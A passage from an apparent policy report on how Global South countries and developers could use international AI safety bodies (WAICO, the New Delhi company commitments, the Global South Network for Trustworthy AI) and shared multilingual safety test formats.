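It also had the least formal structure, scoring 1 out of 5 for its charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and membership. Guey and colleagues wrote in June, before the signing, when nobody had settled who would make decisions or provide funding. The agreement has since created the Council to make decisions, but SESEC's description of the agreement includes no budget.

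Critics worry about China's influence. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, asks whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards. Many members have limited technical capacity, so they might find it hard to reject a method that comes with free training and equipment. The same could happen with American or European help. It is too early to say how WAICO will behave. Guterres does not treat it as a rival to the UN. In Shanghai he called it a "natural development" of China's 2023 proposals on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

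### What the companies promised in New Delhi

The two New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, on usage data and multilingual tests, come from companies that have the models, computers and data most governments lack.

Safety results and usage data could both save a small team a great deal of work. If model makers published safety results for Swahili, a developer in Nairobi could rule out the weakest models before running any tests. Usage data could show what people in Kenya ask, which would help the developer write realistic test questions.

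Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission asked at the February meeting how to "enable compliance" with these voluntary promises. It is still unclear whether the companies have published what they promised. An announcement from a company would not settle the matter, because a company could release a single average for 50 languages, or scores for school exam questions that have nothing to do with safety. To be useful to a developer, the results would have to:

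- name each language and the version of the model;
- report safety separately from general ability;
- say whether native speakers wrote or checked the questions;
- include enough of the questions for someone else to repeat part of the test.

India could ask each company for these four things and publish a table of the replies. That would cost very little and would show which companies had kept their word.

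### The Global South Network's five projects

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI brings together research and civil society organisations instead of governments. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps, and a centre for responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, said at the launch that many Southern countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She argued that because local organisations work close to the people who use AI, they could meanwhile find risks that laboratory tests miss.

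Digital Watch recorded five projects for the network's first year:

| Project | What a developer might get from it |
|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks | Test questions beyond English |
| A classification of gender-related harms | Categories for an incident log |
| Guidelines for public procurement | Advance notice of what a ministry may ask for |
| Better evaluation methods, including for effects on jobs | Ways to measure harm to people who never use the product |
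| Evaluations of health information tools | Evidence on which tools help clinicians |

The Kampala company would benefit most from the first and third. The health project focuses on tools for clinicians, so its findings may not apply to a chatbot that patients use alone.

The network has no power over developers or governments, and its budget is unclear. Its first year ends in February 2027, so it is too early to call any of the five projects late. The procurement guidelines may have the most influence, because a ministry that adopted them could make a voluntary test a condition of sale.

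### Wide membership or working tests

The international bodies with the most members from the Global South have produced the fewest tests. At most two members of the body with the most testing experience are from the Global South.

| Body or agreement | Who belongs | What it can require of a developer | Money it offers | What a developer can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | Ten members, one or two of them Southern | Nothing | None announced | A testing guide and material from the joint tests |
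| UN panel and Dialogue | 193 UN member states, plus 40 experts on the panel | Nothing | A fund, still only proposed in September 2026 | The panel's briefs |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, mostly Southern | Nothing so far | Unclear | Possibly training places |
| New Delhi commitments | Leading AI companies | Nothing; the promises bind only the companies' reputations | None | Usage data and multilingual results, if published |
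| Global South Network | Southern research and civil society groups | Nothing | Unclear | Five planned projects |

Even if the testing network and WAICO joined forces, they would leave out 122 of the UN's 193 members, including India, Nigeria and Uganda. The testing network covers 35 countries, counting each of the EU's 27 states, and WAICO had 37 on SESEC's list. Kenya is the only country in both groups, so together they cover 71.

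Membership matters more for writing a test than for using one, though. Anyone in Uganda can follow the testing network's free published guide, but Uganda has no say in the next edition.

None of the five can compel a developer, so a standard will spread only if someone with power over developers adopts it. Chesterman similarly argues that proposals for global AI governance often explain what "we" should do but not why those who hold power would do it. Governments control access to their markets, while a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. For a small developer, the most effective sponsor may be a health ministry or a large donor that copies the network's guide into its contracts.

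### One system or several

At the Global South Network's launch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras noted that other AI safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN. He wanted them to coordinate instead of competing, and to choose problems that no country could solve alone.

Sharing test questions would reduce the time spent checking them. Suppose three networks each write 1,000 test questions in Swahili, and two speakers each spend four minutes checking every question. The checking would take 400 hours. If the networks shared 600 questions and each wrote 400 of their own, it would take 240 hours. Languages with few trained reviewers would gain the most. A developer would also avoid running three slightly different tests for three funders.

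The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) provides evidence that many governments need help managing the risks of advanced AI. Most of the 24 countries it assessed for readiness had suitable institutions on paper but were weaker at testing systems and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The report recommends that countries coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the results. The sample was not meant to represent the world, so the gaps elsewhere could be larger or smaller.

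Xue Lan of Tsinghua University also asked international organisations to prevent rules from fragmenting (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). But speakers at the same Shanghai conference disagreed about what shared rules should do. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said governance was "not about regulating at the very beginning". A single body would have to settle that disagreement before acting, while separate bodies could each try their own approach.

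Separate bodies can also notice different dangers. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy groups risks into four kinds, including environmental damage and threats to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, contrast this approach with the EU's, which sorts risks by level. They warn that frameworks from the EU and the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, are gaining influence without including most of the countries they call the Global Majority. A single list of harms written by one body in 2023 might well have left out water use by data centres.

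Having several networks also gives developers some protection, because they could turn to another if a powerful member blocked work in one or withdrew its money. Chesterman accepts that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from one another, but finds this view very optimistic at a time when international law itself has so little authority. Governments can also choose whichever body requires the least of them.

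The two sides are easier to reconcile in testing than in law, because networks can disagree about which harms matter and still record results in the same way. Without a treaty or a new organisation, each network could publish its questions in a common file format, label every answer as a refusal, harmful help, nonsense or a good answer, and state the language and model version. A developer could then run one test and send the relevant parts to different funders.

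Kenya is well placed to start because it belongs to the testing network and has signed the WAICO agreement. It could introduce the network's guide in WAICO's training courses and take questions from other African members back to the network. Its institute would need its own computers and enough staff for both jobs, and the network's other members would have to be willing to change the tests in response to those questions.
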